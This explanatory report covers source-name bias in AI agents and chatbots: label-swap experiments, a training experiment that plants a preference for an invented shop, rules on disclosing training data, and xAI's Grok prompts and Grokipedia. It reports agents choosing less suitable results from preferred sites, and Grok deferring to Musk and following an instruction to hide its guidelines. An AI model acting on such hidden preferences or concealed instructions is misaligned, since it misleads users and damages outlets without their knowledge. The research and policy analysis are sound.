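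Another model checked every result against the user's requirements without seeing its source. It agreed with human checkers on 85% to 89% of requirements, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The researchers then paired results that came from different sites but appeared in the same list and met exactly the same requirements.

An agent may favour whatever comes first, so the researchers also had to allow for position. They showed each list repeatedly, moving every result along one place each time, so an agent would see a list of three results as ABC, CAB and BCA in separate runs. If A came from Amazon and B from Walmart, they compared whether the agent selected A when A was first with whether it selected B when B was first, and did the same for the other positions.

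A site could still look popular just because its rivals were weak. The researchers therefore used a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess players, to estimate a strength for every site from all its comparisons. If an average site has a strength of 1, a site's preference score is:

preference score = (s - 1) ÷ (s + 1 + t√s)

Here s is the site's strength, and t reflects how often the agent selects both results or neither. Suppose s is 2.25 and t is 2. In a comparison with an average site, the agent selects only this site's result 36% of the time, only the other site's 16% of the time, and both or neither 48% of the time. The site's score is 36 minus 16, or 20 points.

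The table gives the lowest and highest scores that any of the 12 agents produced for seven common sites.

| Site | Search | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | -6 | +27 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | -21 | -3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | -52 | -19 |
| arXiv | Papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium, a blogging site | Papers | -26 | -5 |

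The agents largely agreed on which sites to favour. For ten of the 12 most common sites, no agent significantly preferred the site while another significantly avoided it. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones, so these preferences may not fade as models improve.

Some of these preferences seem sensible. A Facebook post might mention a hotel's pool and breakfast, and so meet the same requirements as a booking page, but be much less useful to someone who wants a room. Usefulness is a less convincing explanation for a preference between Expedia and Booking.com, which offer much the same service.

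### When the less suitable item wins

Song and colleagues next looked at pairs in which one result met exactly one more requirement than the other. Suppose a user wants a hotel in Lisbon with a pool, breakfast and parking, and one result has all three while the other lacks parking. The researchers counted how often the agent selected the less suitable result, among cases where it selected only one of the two:

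| Less suitable result from | Better result from | Less suitable result won (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred site | Avoided site | 68% |
| Neutral site | Neutral site | 19% |
| Avoided site | Preferred site | 2% |

The 68% covers only comparisons in which the avoided site had the better result, and these were relatively uncommon. In product searches by GPT-5.6 Luna, the better result came from the preferred site in 7,313 comparisons and from the avoided site in 644. The agent chose the less suitable result in almost none of the first group and 92% of the second, or about 7% overall. For academic papers, the same calculation gives about 22%. Luna's rates for pairs of neutral sites were 18% for products and 20% for papers, so relying on the source didn't clearly lead to more mistakes overall, but most of the mistakes came when the avoided site had the better result.

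The researchers identified preferred and avoided sites from the same searches. If an agent chose a result for some unmeasured reason, such as a clearer description, that choice could both raise the site's score and count as a win over a more suitable rival. The researchers therefore had to change the site's name to measure how much the name itself mattered.

### Hiding and swapping web addresses

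The researchers first removed the web addresses from the saved search results and replaced sites' names in the text with "the website". They then restored the addresses, followed by the names. They ran this test on 11 agents and left out Gemini because of its cost.

Restoring both raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 agents, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. These changes are modest compared with the typical scores of +15 and -18 among the most common sites, so other features of the results probably affected the scores too.

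The second experiment was a label-swap test. The researchers paired a result from a preferred site with an equally suitable one from an avoided site and removed the sites' names from the text. They showed the agent each pair with the correct web addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders each time, and the agent had to choose one result. If addresses made no difference, the agent would choose each result equally often under either address.

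All 12 agents chose a result more often when it had the preferred site's address. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for papers, and 3 to 24 for hotels. For three agents, the hotel difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, chose the product with the preferred address 63.5% of the time and the one with the avoided address 36.5% of the time, a difference of 27 points.

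These differences are large partly because the agent had to pick one of two equally suitable results. Using the site to break a tie can be reasonable, since shops differ in delivery times and returns policies. Choosing by site is harder to justify when the other result meets more of the user's requirements.

### Where the preferences might come from

Neither study traces a preference to NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check or any other rating institution. Preferences among shops, hotels and journals also need not come from anyone's verdict. A model can learn from ordinary price lists, for example, that Walmart is cheap. The studies show that a source's name can affect an agent's choice. This is necessary for an inherited verdict to influence the choice through the name, but neither study shows that this happened.

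Khan and colleagues looked for a cause in training text by searching ten large collections for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. This counts against the idea that models favour whichever outlet appears most often with the phrase. However, the count doesn't separate praise from criticism, so the models could still have learned the outlets' reputations from these documents.

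Post-training also seems to affect these preferences. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same version of Llama but post-trained differently, and found that their preferences differed markedly.

Song and colleagues tested one way post-training could create a preference. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two answers and trains it to favour the one marked as better. They took pairs of real products and replaced the shops' names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. The product marked as better was always the one that met more of the user's requirements. But in one version of the training, Kelto's name was on the better product in 80% of the 5,000 pairs.

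The researchers then tested the models on equally suitable products. Before training, three small models chose the target shop, such as Kelto, about half the time. After training, they chose it 70% to 75% of the time. When the shop's name had been on the better product in 20% of training pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. When it had been on the better product in 50% of pairs, they showed almost no preference.

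A developer can teach a model to favour a source without ever rewarding it for doing so. If highly rated outlets tend to supply the better answers in the training examples, the model could learn to favour those outlets without learning their ratings. Checking the grading rules for a rater's list would not reveal the problem, because the association between outlet and answer quality is in the examples.

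The same training could also remove a preference. The three models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time. After training on pairs in which Amazon's name was on the better product exactly half the time, they chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time.

Balancing the pairs worked well in this test, but it teaches a model that source is unrelated to quality. In the researchers' own searches, the sites that agents preferred tended to have more suitable results. The test also used only equally suitable products, so it couldn't show whether the retrained models had become worse at finding the better product. The experiment shows that such training can create a preference, but Song and colleagues don't claim that it created the preferences of existing agents.

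### Filling in a missing price

An agent may also rely on the source when search results leave out information it needs. In one example, a user wanted a *Star Wars* T-shirt for under $50, but neither result gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart result over the eBay one "due to typical Walmart pricing".

To test this explanation, Song and colleagues gave five models pairs of equally suitable products, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop. They then tried three changes: adding the same acceptable price to both products, telling the model that the web address had "no relation whatsoever to the product's price", and telling it that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product.

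| Model | No change | Same price added | Told address is unrelated to price | Told avoided shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price lowered every model's figure, Tulu's by 28 points but Qwen's by only three, so a missing price can't explain most of Qwen's choices. Some of what remained may reflect real differences between the products, because each kept its own shop's address.

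Telling the models that the address was irrelevant had almost no effect. Telling them that the avoided shop was cheap worked for all five models, but it replaced one assumption about the shop with another that might be false. The prompt's writer also has to know beforehand which shop the model avoids.

Khan and colleagues found a similar contrast. Telling models to disregard news sources had failed, but when GPT-4.1 Nano chose between sellers on Amazon, telling it to prioritise price raised how often it picked the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. Models seem to respond better when told what to look for than when told what to ignore.

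An instruction to look for the lowest price is of little use if the agent can't see any prices. Song's agents saw only short extracts and could not open the pages they came from. An agent that can open product pages could check prices before choosing, without anyone having to tell it which shop to trust.

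## What developers are required to disclose

None of the experiments on source names traced a model's preference to a particular rater, partly because outsiders can't see which ratings a commercial developer used. Several laws and policies now push developers to describe their training data or their aims. A hypothetical case can test whether any of them would reveal a rater's role in a model. In this case, a developer licenses a news rater's scores and uses them in four ways. It trains a model on the scores, drops low-scoring sites from its web crawl, tells the people who grade the model's answers to prefer high-scoring sources, and demotes low-scoring sites in the chatbot's search results.

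### The European Union's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including providers of free and open models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The duty began on August 2, 2025, though providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand corrections and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

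Providers must follow the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers both pretraining and post-training but requires much more detail about some kinds of data than others.

It requires very little information about licensed data. A provider ticks "yes" if it has commercial licences from rightsholders, then ticks the type of content, such as text or images. The imaginary developer would tick the same boxes for a news rater's scores as for a collection of novels, without naming the rater.

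If the ratings were free to download, the developer would have to name them only if they made up more than 3% of its public data of that type. A list of 10,000 outlets with 1,000 tokens on each contains 10 million tokens. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens, which is 30,000 times the size of the list. A size threshold makes sense for copyright, but it can leave out a short list of ratings that determines what happens to billions of web pages.

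A developer that crawls the web itself must list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. These lists could indirectly reveal a blocklist. If a developer excluded every site scoring below 60, sites scoring just above 60 would appear on its list while similar sites scoring just below 60 would not. A single missing site is weak evidence of a blocklist, because the site may have blocked the crawler or been too small to make the list. The list also leaves out pages the developer took from Common Crawl, which the form treats as a public dataset.

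The form covers blocklists, keywords and filtering programs only as ways of removing illegal content. It explicitly excludes "data selection practices", and the Commission says it wanted to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Developers must describe the data produced by human grading, but not the instructions given to the graders. The mandatory questions don't cover ratings that only affect search results, although the Commission accepts that such material may significantly influence a model's answers.

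The developer could therefore fill in the form honestly without naming the rater for any of the four uses.

How much a developer must disclose about filtering depends largely on whether the filtered dataset is public. A developer that trained mainly on FineWeb-Edu would have to name it and link to it, and readers who followed the link could learn that Llama 3's scores had determined which pages stayed. The same goes for RefinedWeb and its blocklist of 4.6 million domains. If the developer applied the same filters to its own crawl, it could leave the scores and the blocklist out of the summary.

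The form has these gaps partly because its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their legal rights. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders who ask whether a particular site's content was used in training. An outlet excluded by a blocklist could learn that its content wasn't used, but not why. It would also have no copyright claim, because the developer hadn't trained on its work.

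### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers that offer free or paid generative AI systems to Californians must post a description of the training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and exempts a few uses, such as national defence.

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires developers to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets" and whether they bought or licensed them. This comes closer to naming a rater than anything in the European form, because a developer that trained on a rater's scores would have to identify their source or owner. The law also counts testing and validation as training, so it could cover a fact-checker's collection of false claims that a developer used only to test its chatbot.

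However, the developer only has to publish a "high-level summary". Parker, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, points out that the law neither defines that term nor provides a compliance mechanism. A developer could describe its sources as "commercial data providers" and argue that this was enough.

The developer must also say whether it cleaned or modified its data, and why. "We removed low-quality pages" would meet both requirements. It is unclear from the law's text whether the blocklist is itself a dataset "used in the development" of the system. If it is, the developer would have to give its source. For labelled data, the developer must describe the types of label, such as "better answer" and "worse answer", but doesn't have to disclose the graders' instructions. Ratings that only affect search results aren't training data.

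xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California over the law in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and also argued that it violated the First Amendment. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, though the judge did see "a distinct possibility" of that, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

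xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). No decision appears to have followed by early December, so the law remains in force.

### Models that federal agencies buy

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order names ideas the administration objects to, including "critical race theory" and "unconscious bias". In December the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for federal purchases to follow the order.

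Vendors can meet the order's demand for transparency about "ideological judgments" by disclosing a model's system prompt, according to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

The prompt would reveal a rating if the vendor had put it there, for example by telling the model to prefer outlets that score at least 75. Neither the European form nor the California law requires developers to publish such instructions. But a developer could disclose the whole prompt without mentioning the rater if it had used the ratings in training, or in software that demotes sites before the model sees them. And the vendor has to disclose the prompt only to the agency buying the model, not to the outlets that the ratings affect.

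### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC has proposed using the law against deceptive business practices. In December 2025, another executive order directed the agency to explain how that law applies when states require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The agency asked for comments on a draft on July 1, 2026, after a 2-0 vote (FTC, 2026). In its announcement, it singled out Colorado's AI law, which it says appears to force companies to change their models' answers for ideological reasons.

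The FTC reasons that companies market their systems as useful and accurate, so people don't expect answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives". One example in the FTC's draft, as summarized by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), is a company that secretly trains a model to "correct" supposed historical injustices when it answers factual questions. The company could avoid liability by being truthful about the model's aims. Tech Policy Press notes that a company could still build a slanted chatbot if it didn't imply that the chatbot was neutral, but that the draft treats ordinary marketing as an implied promise of neutrality.

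It is unclear whether the imaginary developer would have anything to disclose under this proposal. It could say that it used the ratings to make answers more accurate, which is what the FTC says users expect. The FTC could reply that the ratings are politically biased and that the developer trained that bias into the model. The agency already treated opinions about the accuracy of news reporting as viewpoints in its order on the Omnicom merger. But the draft concedes that the line "may be difficult to draw", and its clearest example of bias is a model that puts one ideological objective above everything else, which is far more extreme than using ratings as one signal among many.

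The think tank FDD argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for information and for financial, legal and medical help. This is also the best argument for the FTC's proposal. Users can't inspect a model's training, so they depend on what the company tells them about it.

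Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, object that the FTC can't enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. The agency's chairman declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" in 2004 for the same reason. Encyclopedias made similar promises for a century, and the FTC sued their publishers over sales practices but never over bias. Szóka and colleagues accept that the agency can act on some easily disproved claims, such as a publisher's promise that its book would enable readers to prevent most diseases. By that reasoning, the FTC might have a case against a developer that falsely advertised that it used no outside ratings.

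Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. Consumer and civil rights groups have a different objection. According to NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the FTC wrongly treats efforts to reduce discrimination in AI systems as ideological bias that makes the systems less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the agency to withdraw the draft.

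Comments on the FTC's draft policy statement closed on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the agency as processing them. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final policy statement would explain how the agency interprets existing law but would not have the force of law.

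The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rule | Who discloses, and to whom | Level of detail | Ratings in training data | Blocklists of low-rated sites | Labelling guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Providers of general-purpose models, to the public | Names of large public datasets and top crawled sites; little on licensed data | Covered, but usually without the rater's name | Not covered | Not covered |
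| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI, to the public | "High-level summary" | Source or owner | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Types of label only |
| Federal purchasing rules | Vendors, to the purchasing agency | The system prompt can be enough | Not in the prompt | Not in the prompt | Not in the prompt |
| FTC proposal (not final) | Companies that market AI, to consumers | A prominent statement of ideological aims | Only if the FTC sees an ideological aim | Same | Same |

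Only the California law comes close to requiring the rater's name, and only for ratings in the training data. Some developers voluntarily disclose more. Anthropic, for example, names the three organisations that helped it test its models on extremism.

### Ratings a developer chose and ratings it absorbed

No developer could list every verdict in its training text, especially when many pages repeat verdicts without naming their source. Users would also learn very little from a disclosure that a model was trained on text mentioning PolitiFact, because that is probably true of every large model.

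A duty to disclose is much easier to defend for ratings that a developer chose to use than for ratings that a model absorbed with the rest of the web. A developer that licensed or downloaded ratings knows where they came from and can easily name them. It could also have chosen a different rater or none at all. The developer made no such choice about the absorbed ratings and has no list of them to publish. Testing the model's answers would reveal more about those ratings than a disclosure requirement would.

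A developer that trains on RefinedWeb chose the dataset but not its blocklist, which the dataset's creators chose. Naming the dataset should be enough if its documentation describes the list. Developers that use FineWeb-Edu can name Llama 3 as the source of the dataset's scores, but they can't name everyone whose opinions may have influenced Llama 3.

Requiring developers to name the ratings they chose also wouldn't reveal a preference that a model picked up by accident from its training examples, as in the experiment with invented shops.

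### Why outlets and users might need the name

People can't contest a developer's use of a verdict if they don't know about it. Suppose a small news site has a NewsGuard score of 55. Its owner can dispute the score with NewsGuard, but if a developer drops every site below 60 from its training data, the owner has no way of knowing that the site was excluded.

A developer could make a useful disclosure in one line by naming the rater, giving the date of the ratings and stating what it used them for, such as "to exclude sites from the web crawl". A site's owner would then know where to complain and whether the developer had used an outdated score.

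If developers disclosed whose ratings they used, users could compare a disputed answer with another rater's view. Researchers studying why a model agreed with a rater would know which rater's mistakes to look for in its answers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly, in support of the California law, that transparency can help people "make informed decisions as both consumers and citizens". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts, though that doesn't show how many would want ratings disclosed.

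### Trade secrets and gaming

Developers have a reasonable interest in keeping their data methods private. xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A competitor that learned exactly how a developer filtered the web could copy years of work. But naming a rater reveals much less than disclosing the cut-off score, the weight given to the ratings or the other filters. Confidential contracts between raters and developers are a smaller obstacle, since the parties could write new ones that allow disclosures required by law.

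Disclosure could also encourage unreliable sites to game the ratings. A site that failed NewsGuard's tests on false content and responsible reporting, but passed its other three credibility tests, would score 35. It could raise its score to 60 by naming its owner, editors and writers and labelling its advertisements, without making its reporting any more accurate. If the site knew that a developer accepted scores of 60 or more, it would have another reason to make these changes. However, NewsGuard already publishes its criteria, and sites want better scores to attract advertisers. Developers could remove most of the added incentive by keeping the cut-off secret.

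### Pressure from the state

A duty to name raters would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. American courts have let the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think such information might include a model's training sources, system prompt or test results, but not a company's account of its own ideology. They also warn that parts of the law are unsettled.

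By that reasoning, states would find it easier to defend requiring developers to disclose that they licensed a rater's scores than requiring them to say whether the scores were biased. Whether a developer licensed the scores is a matter of fact, even if people disagree about the rater. A court might still decide that naming such a disputed rater is too controversial to require, and xAI's appeal could affect what states can require.

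Even a lawful disclosure requirement could expose raters and developers to political pressure. If developers had to publish which raters they used, officials could learn the names of some NewsGuard customers, which the FTC once demanded from the company. A developer that wanted government contracts might then drop a rater for political reasons, even if its ratings were accurate.

A developer might also replace an outside rater with an in-house list. If the duty to disclose covered only outside raters, the developer could then make the same judgments about news outlets without disclosing them. The duty would have to cover developers' own ratings too.

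## Whether developers should audit, correct or remove inherited verdicts

A developer that knows whose ratings influenced its model still has to decide what to do about them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried to replace judgments that its model had absorbed. During 2025 it repeatedly changed how much its chatbot Grok should trust the press, and then used Grok to write an encyclopedia to compete with Wikipedia.

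### How xAI told Grok to distrust the media

Musk complained that Grok was repeating other people's verdicts. Grok had said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. In June 2025, Musk called this "objectively false" and wrote that "Grok is parroting legacy media", according to ZME Science. When Grok cited Media Matters and *Rolling Stone* to support a critical description of a conservative X account, Musk replied, "Your sourcing is terrible," and said only "a very dumb AI" would believe those two outlets, Futurism reported. He also objected when Grok called *The Atlantic* and the BBC credible, according to Harrison Dupré, in *Why Elon Musk Is Furious and Publicly Raging at His Own AI*.

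Calling *The Atlantic* credible is a verdict on an outlet, but the claim about violence depends on counts of attacks. Grok defended that claim with figures from a journal article and a think tank: 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths since 2016, and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. Someone who distrusts newspapers can check those counts, or dispute how researchers classified an attack, without deciding whether the press is credible.

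xAI responded by changing Grok's system prompt. A version from May 2025 warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and xAI went further in July, according to Fortune (2025). The programmer Simon Willison posted the July text under the username simonw (2025). For controversial questions that required a search, xAI told Grok to find sources representing all parties and to "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased."

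This instruction covers viewpoints, not facts, and looking for sources on every side is sensible. But the instruction applies to all media, whatever their record, and the prompt had no similar warning about posts on X, which xAI encouraged Grok to search widely. xAI also told Grok not to mention its guidelines unless a user asked, so users received xAI's verdict on the media without attribution, as they would an inherited one.

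The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that *The New York Times* tested several versions of the prompt on 41 political questions. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave more neutral answers. However, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, so the test can't show how much of the shift came from distrust of the media.

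Although Grok 4 treated newspapers as unreliable, it sometimes deferred to Musk or xAI, searching for what they had said when users asked for its opinion. xAI then added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", according to Willison (2025).

A more serious risk is that a developer can remove verdicts about its own owner. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt briefly included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking for confirmation, and the company removed it after users complained. Users had found the line because xAI lets them read its system prompts. Outsiders would have had much more trouble noticing if xAI had instead filtered such sources out of the training data.

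### Which sources Grokipedia cites

Musk announced Grokipedia in autumn 2025, a day after Larry Sanger criticised Wikipedia's source list, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk xAI working on ‘Grokipedia’ after Wikipedia co-founder spotlights site’s blacklist*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that Wikipedia was now "a trusted source for AI model training", quoted in The Hill's *Musk says xAI building ‘Grokipedia’ after criticizing Wikipedia*. Musk said that Grok would examine a source such as a Wikipedia page and determine "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", according to Fortune (2025).

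The site opened on October 27. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 99.8% of its articles within three days and compared them with Wikipedia's. More than half carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources overall, and more of them came from sites with poor ratings:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia rates generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
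| Citations to sources Wikipedia rates generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a source Wikipedia has blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with a combined expert rating of at least 0.6 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

For every 100 citations in Wikipedia, about 13 go to sources rated generally reliable and about 3 to sources rated generally unreliable. Grokipedia has roughly 200 citations in their place, of which about 15 go to generally reliable sources and about 11 to generally unreliable ones. The first row therefore doesn't mean that Grok threw out the reliable sources.

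Three of the four rows use Wikipedia's own ratings. Grokipedia's supporters reject those ratings and could read the figures as a success. The last row uses Lin and colleagues' combined ratings and shows the same pattern, although professional raters may share a bias too. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations, and Triedman and Mantzarlis treat both as rough guides.

Some of the findings about Grokipedia don't depend on a rater. It cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times and InfoWars, a conspiracy site, 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. An article can reasonably cite such a site as evidence of what its owners believe. But Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths connected to the Clintons, used InfoWars without warning about its reliability.

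Grokipedia also contained 1,050 citations to conversations that X users had held with Grok, which in effect made Grok its own source. One of these citations supported a claim about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, and linked to a conversation that began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

### Grokipedia after a year

Grokipedia has since moved further from news outlets. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; updated October 2026) compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's share of academic sources was 2.7 times Grokipedia's, while Grokipedia's share of user-generated content, such as tweets and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. In 69 Grokipedia articles also collected in November 2025, the share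 of news fell by 3.6 percentage points in ten months.

By September 2026, 29 of the 1,000 articles cited Grokipedia itself, 269 times in total. The researchers had found no such citations in the 69 earlier articles.

Triedman and Mantzarlis seemed to find the opposite about academic sources, with 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. The two studies covered different articles and counted sources differently. In the later study, by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, about 10% of the Wikipedia citations linked to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. That study classified these citations by the book, usually as academic, whereas a count of websites records only the host site. An auditor's choice of what to count can therefore change which encyclopedia looks more scholarly.

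DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in April 2026 without announcing it. Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that updates resumed in late September. Bill Adair founded PolitiFact, so he isn't a neutral judge of a project that distrusts established media, but he knows the facts of his own life. He found 32 errors in one article about him, and a second article that merged his career with that of a baseball player of the same name. Both articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok". He also credited Grokipedia with adding useful context, and noted that Wikipedia's article about him had no errors but included no criticism of his work.

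Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it, but this was true for only about half of Democrats. The politicians' own ideology explained the difference. Grokipedia moved biographies of the most liberal politicians to the left and those of the most conservative to the right. A developer that replaces a model's trusted sources may therefore get a different change from the one it wanted or its critics feared.

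When his company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Musk described the model as "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI test

Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests of political bias, but the tests mainly examine how a model treats the two sides of an argument. Anthropic has trained Claude not to imply that one ideology is superior and not to try to sway users on high-stakes political questions. In Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4, according to Fortune (2025).

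OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, includes a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together", under which OpenAI promises objectivity by default, with the user in control. OpenAI's researchers found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). GPT-5 stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When it was biased, it mostly expressed personal opinions, covered the two sides unevenly, or used charged language that inflamed the user's emotions.

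Neither evaluation tests whether a model has inherited a rating. If a user asks for the cases for and against requiring identification at polling stations, a model could present both with equal care while taking every fact from outlets that one rater scores above 75. The answer would look even-handed, and the uneven-coverage measure would detect a problem only if leaving out the other outlets weakened one side's case. Grok 4's 96% doesn't measure how it treats newspapers either.

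These evaluations are more than a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones they covered. No major developer appears to have published a label-swap test of its own products since then. The evidence about source preferences comes almost entirely from outside researchers.

### Keeping the source prior

A developer could leave the model's trust in sources alone. *Brand-as-Memory* supports this in part. It does not propose removing that trust, on the grounds that "most of it is warranted", and treats the model's mistakes about particular outlets as the problem. If a user asks about a three-sentence report that a minister has resigned, the text may contain nothing the model can check, which leaves the outlet's record as the best evidence available. Without that evidence, the model would have to treat a careful newspaper and a hoax site the same way.

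But "most" is an average over many outlets, and the mistakes always fall on the same few. An outlet with an undeserved bad reputation could lose readers in every conversation where its name comes up, and its owner would have no one to appeal to. A model can also rank outlets correctly and still give the top ones too much weight. The researchers warn that someone could make a weak story believable by attributing it to a respected outlet, or discredit a sound one by attributing it to a tabloid. Among their seven models, the larger ones generally had stronger priors, so the problem may grow if developers do nothing.

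### Correcting demonstrated errors

A more limited policy is to correct only what the developer can show to be wrong, such as a website attributed to the wrong owner or a score that the rater has since withdrawn. Even the rater should agree to these corrections. The developer doesn't need a theory of good journalism to make them, and the rest of the model's knowledge stays in place.

Correcting only demonstrated factual errors can't resolve most disputes over raters, because the developer still keeps the rater's criteria and weights. No document can establish whether an outlet should lose 7.5 points or 15 for hidden ownership, for example. The developer is also more likely to hear about errors from large outlets with lawyers than from small ones. Someone also has to decide whether an error has been demonstrated. Musk considered Grok's claim about political violence "objectively false", although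 Grok had cited figures for it. A public log of corrections, with the evidence for each, would let others judge whether the developer was correcting errors or removing verdicts it disliked.

Corrections are also hard to make inside a model. The steering method in *Brand-as-Memory* reduced trust in respected outlets as a group and could not adjust trust in a single outlet. Supplying the corrected facts through search is usually simpler, but it works only if the model uses them.

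### Attributing a verdict to its source

Instead of deciding whether a contestable verdict is right, a developer can have the model say whose verdict it is. Suppose a user asks whether the *Beacon*, an imaginary news site, is reliable. A model that asserts a verdict might answer:

> The *Beacon* is an unreliable site that spreads misinformation.

A model that attributes the verdict might answer:

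> NewsGuard gave the *Beacon* 47.5 out of 100 in March 2026 because of false stories, poor sourcing and uncorrected errors. The *Beacon* says it has since corrected them. I haven't checked the stories myself.

The second answer names the rater, so a user who distrusts NewsGuard can ask for another rater's view or look at the stories. Attribution also helped in the dispute over the conservative X account. Grok had named Media Matters and *Rolling Stone*, so Musk and other users could argue about those sources.

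Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences. A user could, for example, choose which raters the model consults. But people may choose raters who already agree with them, and two users could then get opposite answers about the same outlet without learning that the other view exists. Showing a second rater's verdict by default whenever it differs from the chosen rater's would reduce this risk.

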